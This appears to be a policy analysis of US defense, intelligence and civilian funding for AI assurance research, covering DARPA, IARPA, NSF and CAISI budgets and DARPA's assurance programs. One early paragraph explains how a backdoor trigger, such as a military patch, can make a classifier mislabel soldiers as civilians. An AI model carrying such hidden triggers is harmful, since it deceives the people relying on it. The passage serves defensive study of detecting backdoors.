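# Defense and Intelligence Research Agencies as Politically Resilient Funders of AI Assurance

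## Which agencies pay for AI assurance, and what would make their support politically resilient?

AI assurance is research and testing that provide evidence that an AI system will behave as intended, including under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. In the United States, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies have provided much of the funding, and civilian science agencies have provided some. The civilian funding has lately looked fragile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), the White House asked Congress in 2025 to cut research spending at the National Science Foundation by more than half, while planning an increase for military research. Such requests raise the question of whether defense funding survives changes of government better than civilian funding does.

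For example, assurance funding could pay for safeguards on a camera system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network uses each image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the painted centerline, and a controller steers to correct the error. The engineers trained the network on images from clear days. On a wet evening, with lights reflecting off the pavement, the network still outputs a distance, with no sign that the estimate is unreliable. An assurance team would add a monitor, which is separate software that compares each new image with the training images and hands control back to the pilot when they differ too much. The team then has to show that the monitor works on images from conditions the designers never saw.

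Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 50 takes place in unfamiliar conditions, that the network steers dangerously in a fifth of those runs, and that the monitor misses one unfamiliar run in 20. Leaving aside errors in familiar conditions, the aircraft would steer dangerously once in 250 runs without the monitor and once in 5,000 with it. But the second figure assumes that the monitor detects dangerous unfamiliar runs at least as reliably as harmless ones. That may be false, because an image that looks ordinary enough for the monitor to miss could also be the kind that misleads the network. Much assurance work consists of checking assumptions like this one.

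Deliberate attacks make AI systems harder to test. In an example from IARPA's *TrojAI*, an intelligence research program on hidden sabotage, a network classifies people as soldiers or civilians by their clothing, but an attacker has secretly trained it to label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Researchers call such hidden behavior a trojan, or backdoor. It appears only when the input contains the attacker's chosen trigger, in this case the patch, so the network can pass every test that doesn't include one.

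In both cases, somebody has already decided what the system should do, and the remaining task is to check whether it does. Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the right goals, also have to ask where those goals come from and whose they are. The two fields overlap, but an agency can fund assurance generously while caring little about alignment.

### The six bodies

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for high-risk research that might give the military a new capability. A program manager, who usually serves for a few years, designs each program and chooses the universities, companies and laboratories that do the work, which DARPA calls performers. The agency's director answers to the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. DARPA depends on the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of both chambers of Congress. AI assurance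 is an explicit part of its current work. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide*, an open call for research ideas, lists "assured" AI among the office's aims, along with reducing the "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests".

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, applies much the same model to the needs of the intelligence agencies. Its best-known assurance program is TrojAI, which began in 2019 to develop software that detects trojans in finished AI systems. The contractors included the research institute SRI International and the chip designer Arm. Separate testing partners, including Sandia National Laboratories and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helped evaluate the detectors. NIST is a civilian agency, so defense and civilian support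 are not fully separate.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) mainly buys and distributes AI. For assurance, it has supplied test tools and guidance to the people who put AI systems into service. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed it under the same under secretary who oversees DARPA. On September 29, 2026, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and on November 13 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Existing programs and solicitations will continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Outside experts want the office to publish more about itself, as the CDAO used to (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered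 rebrand*).

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing, which checks military systems under realistic conditions. It evaluates systems more than it funds research. The president nominates the director, and the Senate confirms the nominee. The director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress, and is outside the chain of officials who develop and buy the systems being tested.

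The National Science Foundation (NSF) is an independent civilian agency that funds research across the sciences, mostly through grants to university researchers. They propose their own topics, and their peers judge the proposals. The president appoints NSF's director with the Senate's consent, and a National Science Board, required by law, sets its policies. A researcher who wants to study why neural networks fail, with no military use in mind, would normally seek funding here first.

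The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit at NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that it survived the change of administration with a new name and mission statement. After the September 2026 order, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include voluntary agreements with AI developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and a search for backdoors in adversaries' systems. Like DOT&E, it mostly tests systems that others have built.

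DARPA, the CDAO and DOT&E are all part of the Department of Defense, which gained "Department of War" as a secondary title under an order Trump signed in September 2025 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War*, 2025). Congress has been working to write the change into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee backed it in June 2026 (Stassis, *Senate committee backs Department of War name change*, 2026), and the full House did so in July (Freking, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*, 2026). The older name remained in use in draft laws, such as the Senate Appropriations Committee's mid-November bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026).

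### From a request to an award

Funding for a university team that builds taxiway monitors for a DARPA program starts in the budget plans of DARPA and the Pentagon. The White House Office of Management and Budget reviews and revises those plans, which then become part of the president's request to Congress. The request for fiscal year 2026, which began on October 1, 2025, came out in May 2025. A request has no legal force, and Congress often departs from it.

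Congress then acts twice. The Armed Services Committees write the yearly defense authorization act, which permits activities and sets policy but provides no money. This bill normally passes with votes from both parties. The House passed the fiscal year 2027 version by only 216 to 212, and Freking reported that Democrats objected to steep increases for the Pentagon while Republicans were trying to cut civilian programs. Bipartisan support for defense is therefore not guaranteed, although a dispute over the whole bill is weak evidence of how either party regards AI research.

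The money comes from the Appropriations Committees. DARPA's funds are in a "defense-wide" account shared with the Missile Defense Agency, the secretary's office and others, while DOT&E has its own account. Within the defense-wide account, DARPA's money is divided among program elements, which are numbered budget lines that usually hold many research programs each, so the program for taxiway monitors may never appear by name in the law.

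Congress let appropriations lapse at the start of fiscal year 2026, then passed a stopgap law that kept most activities at the previous year's funding level. It did not finish the defense bill until February 3, 2026. These delays hurt new research more than existing research because a stopgap generally does not let the Pentagon start new programs.

Once DARPA has the money, a program manager issues a call for research. For the office-wide call, teams submit short abstracts, DARPA invites the promising teams to submit full proposals, and it then makes several awards. The money is reasonably safe only once the Pentagon has obligated it, or legally committed to spend it. Congress gives the department two years to obligate research money, and until then the money can go elsewhere. During the lapse in appropriations, the Congressional Research Service notes, the administration reportedly used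 $8 billion of unobligated research and testing money to pay the troops.

NSF and CAISI get their money through a similar process but a different law, the appropriations act for commerce, justice and science, so a deal that protects DARPA's funding does not protect NSF's. IARPA's budget is classified, and outsiders cannot trace any of its money until the agency announces a program.

A reconciliation act is a budget law that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas an ordinary appropriations bill in practice needs 60 votes out of 100, and so usually some from the minority party. The act that Trump signed on July 4, 2025 included funds for defense research, and the White House counted on them so heavily that its planned increase for military research in 2026 would otherwise have been a cut. One party can provide such funds without the other, but nothing obliges the next Congress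 to repeat them, even though budget tables label them "mandatory". The Senate Appropriations Committee, with a majority from the president's own party, complained about this in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, writing that progress depends on steady yearly increases and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone".

### Where politics can strike

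Political resilience is the degree to which funding for a line of research continues at a similar level and on similar terms after a change of party or leadership. Leadership is included because a new secretary of defense or agency director can reverse a predecessor's choices under the same president. Politics can interrupt funding at four levels: the agency's total budget, the program, the office that does the testing, and the individual award or its terms.

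The total budget is the most visible of these and probably the best protected, because a lasting cut normally needs the consent of Congress. When the president asked to halve NSF's research spending, Congress reduced the agency's overall budget by about 3 percent. The president's request was therefore a poor guide to NSF's resilience. But even after Congress appropriates money, an administration can freeze it or lay off the staff who would have spent it.

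An individual program has much less protection. A program element funds many programs, so DARPA's leaders can drop one and start another without changing the total. A steady agency budget is therefore weak evidence that funding for assurance research is secure, and judging that requires tracking individual programs.

DARPA and IARPA programs have a planned length from the start, usually divided into phases, and the agencies routinely drop performers whose results are weak. A program that completes its planned phases has ended on schedule, whoever is president at the time, and its ending is not by itself a sign of lost political support. Early cancellation counts against political resilience if officials acted because priorities or leaders had changed, not because the research had failed. A program that finishes on time but has no successor is harder to interpret. The agency might consider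 the problem solved, have handed it to someone else, or have lost interest under new leaders. Telling these apart requires evidence about what the agency funded next.

Testing offices need separate attention because their value depends on independence as well as money. At CAISSI, a larger budget request has coincided with changes that could weaken its independence. Its director was out within days of being hired in April 2026, and a replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The center has stopped publishing its research, and two former government officials said anonymously that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings will be softened to suit the AI industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the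 center more prominence and money. Meanwhile, NIST planned to raise the center's yearly budget from $11 million to $28 million.

A firm basis in law might help such an office by making it hard to abolish, but it does less to guarantee that the office has enough staff or that anyone may read its findings. DOT&E has a firm legal basis, but the Pentagon still cut its staff in 2025. CAISI lacked one when Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, announced a bill to make its work permanent, as MeriTalk reported.

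The individual award is the most vulnerable of the four. An agency can end a grant or contract without a vote in Congress, and the loss does not show in the agency's total, though it can close a laboratory. The Congressional Research Service lists reported grant terminations among the reasons researchers may receive a different amount from what Congress provided for 2026. Terms can also change while the payments continue. If a new administration kept funding the team with the taxiway monitor but required official approval before it published, or barred its foreign students from the work, the budget tables would not show the change, and other aircraft designers might never learn how often the monitor failed.

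## Are defense research budgets steadier than civilian ones, and why might they be?

In the regular appropriations for fiscal year 2026, Congress cut DARPA by about 2 percent and NSF by about 3.4 percent, a small gap given DARPA's reputation for being politically safe and NSF's for being exposed. The gap was wider in President Trump's budget request, which would have cut NSF by more than half, and in a separate law, passed with only Republican votes, that gave DARPA extra money and NSF none. Since 2001, DARPA has grown slightly faster than NSF but has also taken deeper cuts.

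### Why people expect defense research to be safe

The political economist Linda Weiss argued in *America Inc.?* (2014) that American governments can use national security to justify spending on new technology at a scale they could not otherwise defend, because many politicians distrust government involvement in industry. On this view, a legislator who would vote against a university grant for studying neural networks may accept the same work when DARPA pays for it. The Congressional Research Service notes a more direct argument from some members of the defense community, who regard adequate support for science and technology as essential to keeping American forces ahead of their rivals.

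The case that defense research budgets are protected also depends on how Congress handles defense, since a good reason for spending money does not guarantee that Congress will provide it every year. This starts with the annual defense authorization act. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and the final version usually wins many votes from both parties. The House and Senate roll-call votes on three recent acts show this pattern.

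| Defense authorization act for fiscal year | House, first version | House, final version | Senate, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 219–210 | 310–118 | 87–13 |
| 2025 | 217–199 | 281–140 | 85–14 |
| 2026 | 231–196 | 312–112 | 77–20 |

In each of these years, the House's Republican majority first passed a bill that most Democrats opposed. House and Senate negotiators then dropped or softened many of the disputed provisions, and the compromise passed easily. The House's 216–212 vote on the 2027 bill in July 2026 is therefore less unusual than it seems on its own.

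According to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, the usual pattern broke in the Senate, where Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier because they objected to the war in Iran. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that supporting anything in defense now amounted to supporting that war. House Republicans also arranged to attach a voter identification bill to the measure before sending it to the Senate. Neither dispute concerned research, but a research agency whose authorization is in the same bill has to wait for both to end.

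NSF's history suggests that if the defense authorization failed one year, the effect on funding could be small. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), NSF had no authorized funding level from fiscal year 2014 through 2022, yet Congress raised its appropriation from $6.9 billion in 2013 to $8.8 billion in 2022. A 2022 law then authorized far more, starting at $11.9 billion for 2023 and rising to $18.9 billion for 2027, but appropriations stayed near $9 billion.

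The appropriations process more strongly supports the case that defense research budgets are steadier. Each chamber's Appropriations Committee has a defense subcommittee, whose bill funds little else. Once party leaders have settled the total, DARPA competes for money with ships and missiles, while NSF competes with NASA and the Justice and Commerce Departments for a much smaller sum.

The fiscal year 2026 bills show how this can narrow the range of likely outcomes. For NSF, the House committee proposed a cut of 23 percent and the Senate committee a cut of less than 1 percent, so its managers had to plan for anything between $7 billion and $9 billion. For all Pentagon research and testing, the House voted for an increase of 4 percent and the Senate committee proposed a cut of less than 1 percent. Both final figures were close to the more generous proposal, which was the Senate's for NSF and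 the House's for the Pentagon.

But the Pentagon's figure is a department-wide total, and an individual agency's budget can fall even in a good year for the department. The same law raised the Army's research account by 17 percent and cut the Space Force's by 20 percent.

Geography is another common explanation. Rebecca Thorpe argued in *The American Warfare State* (2014) that many legislators support military spending because their districts' economies have come to depend on it. Kenneth Mayer was more skeptical in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), finding that Pentagon officials steer contracts to win votes less often than is commonly believed. The argument applies better to shipyards and aircraft factories than to DARPA, whose contracts last a few years and go to scattered teams of specialists, so ending a program on taxiway monitors, for example, would noticeably affect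 few local economies.

NSF also has geographic support, some of it built deliberately through EPSCoR, a program for states that have historically received little federal research money. In its 2026 request, the White House proposed cutting EPSCoR by 57 percent, to $108 million. The House committee, which was willing to cut NSF as a whole by almost a quarter, directed $250 million to the program, and the Senate committee directed at least $255 million. So spreading money across states does seem to win votes, but civilian agencies can do it too.

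Finally, DARPA is small relative to the Pentagon. The department's total for fiscal year 2026 was $1.01 trillion, according to a Congressional Research Service report on weapons funding, and DARPA received less than half of 1 percent of it. Cutting DARPA would do little to balance the federal budget, and few voters have an opinion about the agency.

Being small can also leave research budgets exposed, because leaders who need money urgently may find research the easiest thing to postpone. During the 2025 lapse in appropriations, the administration reportedly took $8 billion from research and testing to pay troops, nearly twice DARPA's yearly budget. The Congressional Research Service could not determine which research accounts the money came from or whether the department would return it.

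### What the president asked for and what Congress provided

The figures below are in billions of dollars. Those for DARPA come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the line-by-line budget for research, development, test and evaluation that accompanies the president's request.

| | DARPA | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 4.41 | 9.06 |
| Fiscal year 2026, regular appropriations | 4.32 | 8.75 |
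| Change from 2025 | −2.0% | −3.4% |
| Fiscal year 2026, reconciliation money | 0.47 | none |
| Fiscal year 2027, president's request | 5.04 | about 4 |
| Change from regular 2026 appropriations | +17% | about −54% |

For fiscal year 2026, the president requested $3.9 billion for NSF, a cut of 57 percent, and Congress provided more than twice the requested amount. He then requested about the same amount for 2027. The president proposed very different funding changes for DARPA and NSF, but the changes Congress made through regular appropriations were less than two percentage points apart.

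Even that gap depends on what one counts. DARPA's 2025 figure is what the agency had after transfers, while its 2026 figure is what Congress enacted, which transfers can still change. NSF's 2025 figure includes $234 million that NSF never got to spend on large research facilities. Congress had labeled it emergency money, which let the president cancel it by declaring that there was no emergency, and he did so in March 2025. Without that money, NSF had $8.83 billion in 2025 and its 2026 cut was about 0.9 percent, smaller than DARPA's.

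The cancellation also shows that a request to cut an agency's budget matters even when Congress rejects it, because the officials who write the request also run the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, NSF reportedly lost about a third of its staff between January and July 2025, before Congress had settled the 2026 budget. The request also proposed a 77 percent cut in the number of "rotators", scientists on loan from universities for two to four years who help decide what NSF funds. A comparison of appropriations would not measure the effect of losing staff. Congress can restore an agency's money in a single law, but the agency cannot rehire experienced staff as quickly, and without them it takes longer to award grants.

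DARPA had no such conflict with the White House over its total budget. That is an advantage, but it comes from the preferences of one administration. A politically resilient agency would also have to do reasonably well under leaders who do not favor it.

The contrast between the two agencies is weaker still for AI, which had some protection at NSF that the agency as a whole lacked. In the same request that would have cut NSF by more than half, the White House sought $655 million for the agency's AI work, 3 percent more than in 2024, and named AI as one of three activities to protect. The Senate committee directed NSF to spend at least as much on AI as in 2024 and expressed support for research on the "transparency, interpretability, and explainability of AI", subjects close to assurance.

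It is less clear how much a researcher working on assurance would have gained. The White House wanted to cut NSF's directorate for computer science and engineering by 65 percent, from $989 million to $346 million. The AI total spans directorates and can include building AI systems or applying them to other sciences, so an administration could keep it steady while ending every grant that studies why neural networks fail.

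### The party-line money

DARPA's regular appropriation fell by 2 percent in 2026, but its total funding rose by 8.6 percent. The increase came entirely from the reconciliation act of July 2025. The Senate passed the act 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House passed it 218 to 214. No Democrat in either chamber voted for it.

DARPA's recent growth is evidence that Republicans were willing to spend more on defense research when they controlled Congress and the White House. It does not show what Democrats would do, so it does not support the claim of bipartisan protection. Democrats were opposing a much broader bill, so their votes do not show that they wanted to cut DARPA.

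Little of the money seems to have been for AI assurance. DARPA's share was $467 million, of which $250 million is in a single line for research on manufacturing, supply chains and logistics. That $250 million matches what Congress provided for the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, a DARPA effort to find out whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer. Another $698 million, which the department does not count in DARPA's total, was for DARPA's part in Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defense system. The act also set aside $250 million for the "artificial intelligence ecosystem", a term that could cover almost any work on AI.

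Across the Pentagon, reconciliation provided $65 billion of the $210 billion planned for research and testing in 2026. Some of it replaced regular money instead of adding to it. Department of War figures show the Space Force's regular research funding falling from $18.5 billion to $14.8 billion, while $5.5 billion of reconciliation money more than filled the gap. The Space Force's total grew 10 percent as a result, but more than a quarter of it was one-time money.

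Congress also had less say over the details. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Armed Services Committees write the defense part of a reconciliation bill, and in 2025 they did not publish the statement that appropriators normally provide, linking each provision to a budget line. The money remains available until September 2029, although the department told Congress that it planned to spend all of it in fiscal year 2026. This flexibility was part of the attraction for officials. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting chief financial officer, said in April 2026 that the department had again asked for reconciliation money for "things that were kind of a one-time plus up". Representative Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House defense appropriations subcommittee, told Air Force officials that he would rather see their priorities in the regular budget or in a supplemental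 request.

Civilian science has had similar windfalls. In 2009 the economic stimulus law, which passed the House without a Republican vote, gave NSF $3.0 billion on top of its regular appropriation of $6.5 billion. That boost was proportionally far larger than DARPA's in 2026, and it did not recur. Both cases suggest that an agency favored by the party in power can get a large funding increase for a year or two, but that its regular appropriation better predicts its later funding.

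Defense now looks unlikely to get another windfall from reconciliation. The Pentagon based its 2027 budget on $1.15 trillion in regular funds and $350 billion through reconciliation. Republicans passed a second reconciliation act in June 2026, but CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* notes that it provided $70 billion for immigration enforcement and border security and nothing for defense. Before passing a third, both chambers would have to adopt a new budget resolution. In September, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Congress had not moved forward with the request and that the department was weighing what to do if it failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* predicted that Democrats would block any such bill if they won either chamber. They won both in November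 and take control in January 2027.

DARPA is less exposed to this than many parts of the Pentagon. Its $5.04 billion request for 2027 is entirely in the regular budget, and only its Golden Dome work, for which the department wants another $174 million, depends on reconciliation. DARPA still faces an indirect risk because the Pentagon put drones, munitions and most of Golden Dome in the reconciliation request. If that request fails, officials will want to move the most urgent items into the regular budget, where they would compete with DARPA and everything else.

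### DARPA and NSF since 2001

Two or three budgets under one president are not enough to judge how changes of party affect funding, so the table below gives regular funding, in billions of dollars, for the last fiscal year that began under each recent president. DARPA's figures before 2025 are rounded.

| Fiscal year | President when it began | DARPA | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Clinton | about 2.0 | 4.43 |
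| 2009 | Bush | about 3.0 | 6.49 |
| 2017 | Obama | about 2.9 | 7.47 |
| 2021 | Trump | about 3.5 | 8.49 |
| 2025 | Biden | 4.41 | 9.06 |

Before adjusting for inflation, DARPA's budget grew by about 120 percent over the whole period and NSF's by 105 percent. DARPA's grew faster than NSF's after 2017, rising by about a fifth during Trump's first term and about a quarter during Biden's. Growth under presidents of both parties is what we would expect if defense research were politically protected, and it is the best evidence of protection in DARPA's budget. But we would not expect what happened from 2009 to 2017, when DARPA's budget shrank slightly even before adjusting for inflation and NSF's grew by 15 percent.

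The sharpest test in that period was the sequester of 2013, a set of automatic cuts that Congress had enacted in 2011. Congress intended the threat of these cuts to force the parties to agree on reducing the deficit. It included defense on the theory that legislators, especially Republicans, would never let the military take such a cut. The parties failed to agree, and the cuts went ahead. Affected defense accounts lost nearly 8 percent, while most affected civilian accounts lost 5 percent.

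In the one recent episode in which Congress cut defense and civilian spending together, DARPA lost more than NSF. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told Congress in 2014 that the agency's budget had fallen by 20 percent after inflation between 2009 and 2013, with the sequester coming on top of several smaller reductions. Over the same four years, NSF's regular appropriation fell by less than 1 percent after inflation. It fell by 2.1 percent before inflation in 2013, but by the next year it had passed its earlier level.

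NSF's budget has been very steady from year to year. From 2001 through 2025, Congress reduced it noticeably only three times, in 2005, 2011 and 2013, and never by more than about 2 percent. The 3.4 percent cut in 2026 was the largest since 1976. DARPA's budget has been less steady, with larger changes in both directions. It rose by more than a tenth in 2019 and again in 2022, increases that laboratories would welcome, but it had almost no growth in the two years between.

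The long series also shows that presidents' requests have been poor predictors of NSF's eventual budget. Each of Trump's four first-term requests, for fiscal years 2018 to 2021, was below the previous year's appropriation, and for 2020 he asked for a cut of 12.5 percent. Congress gave NSF an increase every time, and after inflation its budget grew by 4 percent between 2017 and 2021. Biden then asked for large increases, and his highest request was $11.3 billion, for 2024. Congress provided $9.1 billion that year, which after inflation was 7 percent less than in 2021. (This excludes a supplement of about $1 billion in 2023.)

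It is probably unsafe to assume that Congress will ignore the requests of 2025 and 2026 as it did the earlier ones. The earlier requests were for cuts of roughly 4 to 13 percent, while the recent ones were for cuts of more than half. In 2025 a House committee was also willing to go almost halfway toward the president's figure. And this time the administration shed a third of NSF's staff while Congress was deciding, which it had not done during the first term. The history does support the narrower claim that for 25 years, under three Republican terms and three Democratic ones, Congress has kept NSF's regular appropriation at least as steady as DARPA's.

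Because IARPA's budget is classified, nobody outside the government can extend this comparison to it.

### Some defense research is safer than the rest

Pentagon spending on basic research, meaning science without a specific military application in view, is not growing, even though the total for research and testing has risen steeply. The Department of War figures below are in billions of dollars and include reconciliation money.

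| | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research, development and testing | 143.3 | 210.4 | 343.7 |
| Advanced components and prototypes | 35.7 | 42.4 | 103.8 |
| Basic research | 2.68 | 2.40 | 2.14 |
| Army basic research | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| DARPA basic research | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

If Congress adopted the request, total spending would be 2.4 times its 2025 level, but spending on basic research would be 20 percent lower. Basic research's share of the total would fall from 1.9 percent to 0.6 percent.

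Part of the decline is an accounting effect, because the 2025 figure for basic research includes $326 million in a department-wide line that has no money in 2026 or 2027. Without that line, regular funding for basic research was almost exactly flat in 2026, and the entire decline is in the 2027 request, which Congress may reject. Defense science, like NSF, sometimes depends on Congress to reject cuts that a president requests. For 2026, the administration asked for 10 percent less for the Pentagon's science and technology budget, which covers basic research, applied research and early technology development, and for 20 percent less for applied research alone. Congress provided about $21.6 billion for science and technology in regular appropriations, well above the $19.2 billion requested.

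In 2026 the Army had three research budget lines named for artificial intelligence and machine learning, totaling $68 million. They covered basic research, applied research and advanced technology. The Army requested no money for them for 2027, though the work may continue under other names, since the services often rearrange their budgets. Money for the Army's university and industry research centers fell from $110 million in 2025 to $72 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $54 million. Most of the new money is for building and fielding weapons, and a university group that studies the reliability of neural networks is funded from the part of the budget the administration wants to shrink.

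DARPA is an exception. The request would raise its basic research by 8 percent while cutting the Army's by more than a quarter. In the same request, the Pentagon wants to cut the budget of its operational test office by two thirds. These differences make "defense" too broad a category for judging how safe a line of research is.

DARPA's budget has also become harder to follow. In 2025 it included $353 million for information and communications technology. In 2026 the agency replaced its applied research lines with new ones named for broad military purposes, such as "Warfighting Performance" and "Access and Awareness". The largest, with $1.3 billion in regular funds, is for manufacturing, maintenance and supply chain management. None is named for AI or computing, so readers can tell even less than before about what DARPA spends on AI assurance.

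### Where the 2027 budget stands

Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026, without regular appropriations for either agency. A stopgap law, which the House had cleared a month earlier, keeps the government open until December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). By late November the Senate had released all 12 of its appropriations bills, according to Brumidi Group's *Appropriations Update* (2026), but Congress had not finished work on them. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, wrote that the most likely next step is another stopgap. The White House has reportedly suggested running it to March 31, and some Democrats would prefer February.

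Stopgaps can treat agencies differently because Congress can add exceptions. The White House has already asked for some, including more money for defense and for Golden Dome. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said in November that the next stopgap might contain exceptions, but he didn't say which. If Congress agrees to the White House's list, the Pentagon will have an advantage that would not appear in the regular bills. However, nothing on the reported list is for DARPA's general research.

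A stopgap without exceptions would suit NSF better than DARPA. NSF would continue at the rate of its regular 2026 appropriation, $8.75 billion a year, which is more than double what the president wants. DARPA would continue at $4.32 billion, which is 14 percent below its request and about 10 percent below its 2026 total, since the reconciliation money would not repeat. If such a stopgap lasted all year, NSF would have the steadier budget. A full-year stopgap is plausible, since the military spent all of fiscal year 2025 under one for the first time in its history, as the Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its statement on the 2027 bill.

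The committee's defense bill would provide $1.073 trillion, almost exactly what the president requested for the activities the bill covers. Within that total, the committee wants to add $92 billion for munitions, drones, shipbuilding and other priorities, which implies cuts of a similar size elsewhere in the bill. The committee and the president could therefore agree on the total and still disagree substantially about research.

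If the next stopgap runs into February or March, the new Democratic majorities will write the final spending bills for a Republican president to sign. DARPA's proposed 17 percent increase would then need support from the Democrats, who voted against the agency's last increase.

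## Has DARPA kept funding AI assurance across administrations, and what has it produced?

DARPA has run at least one assurance program every year since 2012, under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden and then Trump again. Programs usually ended after about four years, as DARPA had planned from the start, and there is no sign that a change of president cut one short. The programs have produced good methods for finding failures in AI systems, free test software and demonstrations on real vehicles, but no way to guarantee that a large neural network will behave safely in conditions its designers did not foresee.

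| Program | Start | End | Presidents in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS | 2012 | 2017 | Obama, Trump |
| Explainable AI | 2017 (call for proposals in 2016) | 2021 | Obama, Trump, Biden |
| Assured Autonomy | 2018 (planned in 2017) | 2022 (planned) | Trump, Biden |
| GARD | December 2019 (planned) | Fiscal year 2024 | Trump, Biden |
| AI Cyber Challenge | August 2023 | August 2025 | Biden, Trump |
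| AI Quantified | 2024 (call) | Active in 2025 | Biden, Trump |
| SABER | March 2025 (call) | Active in 2025 | Trump |
| CLARA | 2026 (proposals due in April) | 2028 (planned) | Trump |

DARPA's program managers have wide freedom, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*. But their terms are short, so a program can outlast its manager. Hava Siegelmann was the technical contact for GARD's call for proposals in 2019, and by 2021 Bruce Draper was speaking for the program.

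DARPA started new AI assurance programs under three successive administrations. Assured Autonomy and GARD began in Trump's first term, the AI Cyber Challenge and AI Quantified under Biden, and SABER and CLARA in Trump's second term. New programs are a better test of political resilience than the survival of existing ones, because programs end on schedule anyway and an administration that disliked assurance research could just start no more. SABER is weak evidence, because its call came out seven weeks after the inauguration and officials probably planned most of it under Biden. CLARA is stronger evidence, because it came more than a year into the new term.

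### Two programs from the Obama years

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program funded research on whether programmers could write vehicle software that hackers could not take over. Its researchers rebuilt critical software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its specification. The helicopter's new software ran on seL4, a small operating-system core that already had such a proof. Professional hackers who were given access to one part of the helicopter's computer tried for six weeks to break into the rest and failed.

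HACMS dealt with ordinary software, not AI. Its methods need a precise specification, and nobody knows how to write one for "recognize the centerline in this picture". But the methods can be applied to the conventional code around a neural network, and DARPA has kept paying for them. DARPA (2022) lists several programs on certifying, patching and hardening software. In its June 2026 office-wide call, DARPA named formal methods as its preferred way to make military software resilient.

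The Explainable AI program studied whether a system could explain its outputs well enough for people to know when to trust it. Research teams built several kinds of explanation, such as highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the result, and tested them on users. In a 2021 retrospective, program designer David Gunning and his colleagues reported that people preferred systems that gave explanations. However, the explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. A user's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore poor evidence that the system is reliable.

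### Assured Autonomy

To certify a conventional aircraft system, engineers prepare an assurance case, an argument linking claims such as "the aircraft stays on the runway" to evidence from tests and analysis. They normally finish it before the aircraft enters service. In *Assured Autonomy*, the briefing that introduced the program, Neema (2017) explained why this approach fails for systems that learn from data. Their behavior depends on whether conditions resemble the training data, and testing every possible condition would take far too long. For self-driving cars, he cited an estimate from the research organization RAND that testing would require 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

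Neema's solution was to treat evidence from the design stage as conditional. For example, engineers might show that a taxiing system keeps an aircraft near the centerline as long as the camera images resemble those used in training. A run-time monitor then checks whether that condition still holds. If it does not, the evidence no longer supports the claim that the aircraft is safe, so software that tracks the assurance case lowers the confidence assigned to that claim. The aircraft can then slow down or stop. The design-stage analysis identifies what the monitor must watch, and the assurance case determines what a warning means for the safety of the whole vehicle.

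He also set illustrative targets. Monitoring was to use no more than 50 percent of a system's normal resources in the first phase and 10 percent by the last. The number of physical trials needed was to fall from 10,000–100,000 to 10–100.

TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing built for the program, is a real counterpart to the camera-guided taxiing aircraft. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) looked for its failures at the design stage. They used a flight simulator and VerifAI, a toolkit that varies the weather, time of day and starting position and scores how close each run comes to breaking a requirement. The aircraft started up to 8 meters from the centerline. It had to get within 1.5 meters of it in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

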